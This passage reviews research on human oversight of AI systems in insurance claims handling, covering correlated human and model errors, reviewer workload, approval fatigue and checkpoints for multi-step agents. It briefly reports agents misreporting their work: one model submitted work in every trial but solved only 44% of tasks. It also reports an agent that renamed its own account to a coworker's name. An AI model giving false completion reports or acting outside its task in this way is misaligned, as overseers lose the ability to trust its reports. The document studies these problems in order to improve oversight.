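In *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), people and four models tried to recognise synthetic images presented as legal evidence. Their successes and failures correlated at 0.66 to 0.84 between any two models, but at only 0.26 to 0.34 between the human raters and any one model. A person therefore seems to be a more independent check than a second model, though the difference varies with the task. Using better models may not make the second model more independent, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language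 Models* (2025) found that more accurate models made more similar errors.

Telling a model to think differently from people does not reliably prevent it from sharing their errors. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) found that human and model errors in forecasting tended to go in the same direction. The researchers tried prompts that asked the model to correct likely human errors, argue the contrary or use other information, but the errors remained positively correlated in nearly every case.

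A person and a model make more of the same errors when one sees the other's answer first. Amoei and colleagues cite an analysis of 58 cases in which a model gave every diagnosis on the clinician's list 48% of the time when it answered second and 3% of the time when it answered first.

Amoei and colleagues propose that each hospital measure the overlap between clinicians' and the model's errors on its own cases, and reject the model if shared errors exceed 1.2 times the number expected by chance. This takes a lot of data. At the error rates in their example, even if a clinician's and a model's errors were independent, the model would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000. For most insurers, planting known errors in the handlers' queue would be an easier way to measure the catch rate. They would need to repeat the measurement after each model update, because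 a new model can be more accurate on average but make a larger share of its errors on claims that handlers also get wrong.

### When the queue grows

The recalibrated threshold in the example doubles the handlers' queue, and the calculation assumed that they would still catch 65% of the errors. That is optimistic if the insurer doesn't hire anyone. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, analyse a mathematical model in which the chance of missing an error falls as review time r increases:

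p(r) = p∞ + (p₀ − p∞)e^(−κr)

Here p₀ is the chance of missing an error with no review, p∞ is the chance that remains after unlimited review, and κ measures the reviewer's skill. Suppose that handlers miss every error if they spend no time, 35% of errors if they spend ten minutes, and 10% with unlimited time. The formula then implies that they miss 57% of errors in five minutes and catch 43%.

With twice as many claims and half the time for each, the handlers would accept about 470 of the 820 wrong answers in their queue. About 675 wrong decisions would get through in total, so recalibration would prevent only about 25 errors instead of 210. The handlers would correct more errors, about 350 a month instead of about 290, so a manager who counted only corrections might think review had improved.

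Bartolucci and Vivo show that checking less can be a rational response to a long queue, because time spent on one case delays all the others. In their model, reviewers under pressure let more low-risk and medium-risk answers through unchecked and spend less time on the risky ones. Some of the errors they miss come back as complaints or repairs, which lengthen the queue further. Bartolucci and Vivo derive these results mathematically and do not test them on real reviewers.

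Some evidence comes from real work. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) cites research on patent examiners whose promotions left them fewer hours per application. They searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were on average less likely to be valid.

Experiments on workload are less consistent. In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025), 204 students supervised simulated air traffic with software that missed 6 of 30 conflicts between aircraft. The students caught fewer of the missed conflicts when they had reported a higher workload or more fatigue than usual. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025), most of the 129 participants failed to overturn the system's errors. Showing the faces for two seconds instead of ten did not make this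 significantly worse, but each participant saw only two system errors at each speed, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

An insurer can monitor for this problem. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends a maximum workload per reviewer for each level of risk. It also lists measures to track, including the age of the queue, approvals per hour, time spent per case and the share of planted errors that reviewers catch. If approvals per hour rise while the catch rate falls, the insurer needs more handlers or fewer claims in the queue.

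### Agents that take many steps

So far the model has given one answer per claim. An agent might read the form, look up the policy, check the weather, calculate the amount and issue the payment. If each of ten steps goes wrong 2% of the time, independently of the others, the share of runs with at least one error is

1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.18

But the steps are not independent, because each one builds on the agent's earlier output. If all the errors fell in the same few runs, only 2% of runs would contain any. The score for each step could be perfectly calibrated in either case, so it reveals little about the whole run. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) makes this point and adds that a confidence score at the last step comes too late, because the agent may already have paid the claim.

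An agent's report that it has finished is also weak evidence that it succeeded. Jarmak describes tests of four models on 50 tasks. One model submitted work in every trial but solved the task in only 44% of them.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) traced where errors began in 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. The median error entered 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence contradicting the error before the run failed, but in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. A language model did the tracing. The study covered only failed runs, so it doesn't show how often agents notice such evidence and recover.

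Wang and colleagues describe an agent that had to ask a coworker named Alex Turner where some code was. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else and spent 81 turns waiting for a reply. Restarting the agent from an earlier point would not have restored the account's name. The researchers judged that restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs.

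People also find long agent runs hard to check. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports user studies in which participants who read a detailed log of an agent's actions missed small errors with large effects. A new display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but their final judgements were not meaningfully more accurate.

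If every step needed approval, the larger insurer's handlers would face 100,000 requests a month, at ten steps per claim. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, warn of "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying attention to what they approve. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* proposes letting software approve low-risk steps that can be undone, and keeping human review for steps that are irreversible, unusual or high-impact. The home insurer could let the agent gather documents without approval but require a handler's approval before it sends a refusal or a payment.

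The effect of such a checkpoint is harder to estimate than that of a threshold on finished answers. Chatrath and colleagues could test many thresholds on saved runs without running the agents again. But when a person intervenes partway through a run, the agent's later steps change, so the insurer has to run the agent again with the checkpoint in place and count the remaining errors.
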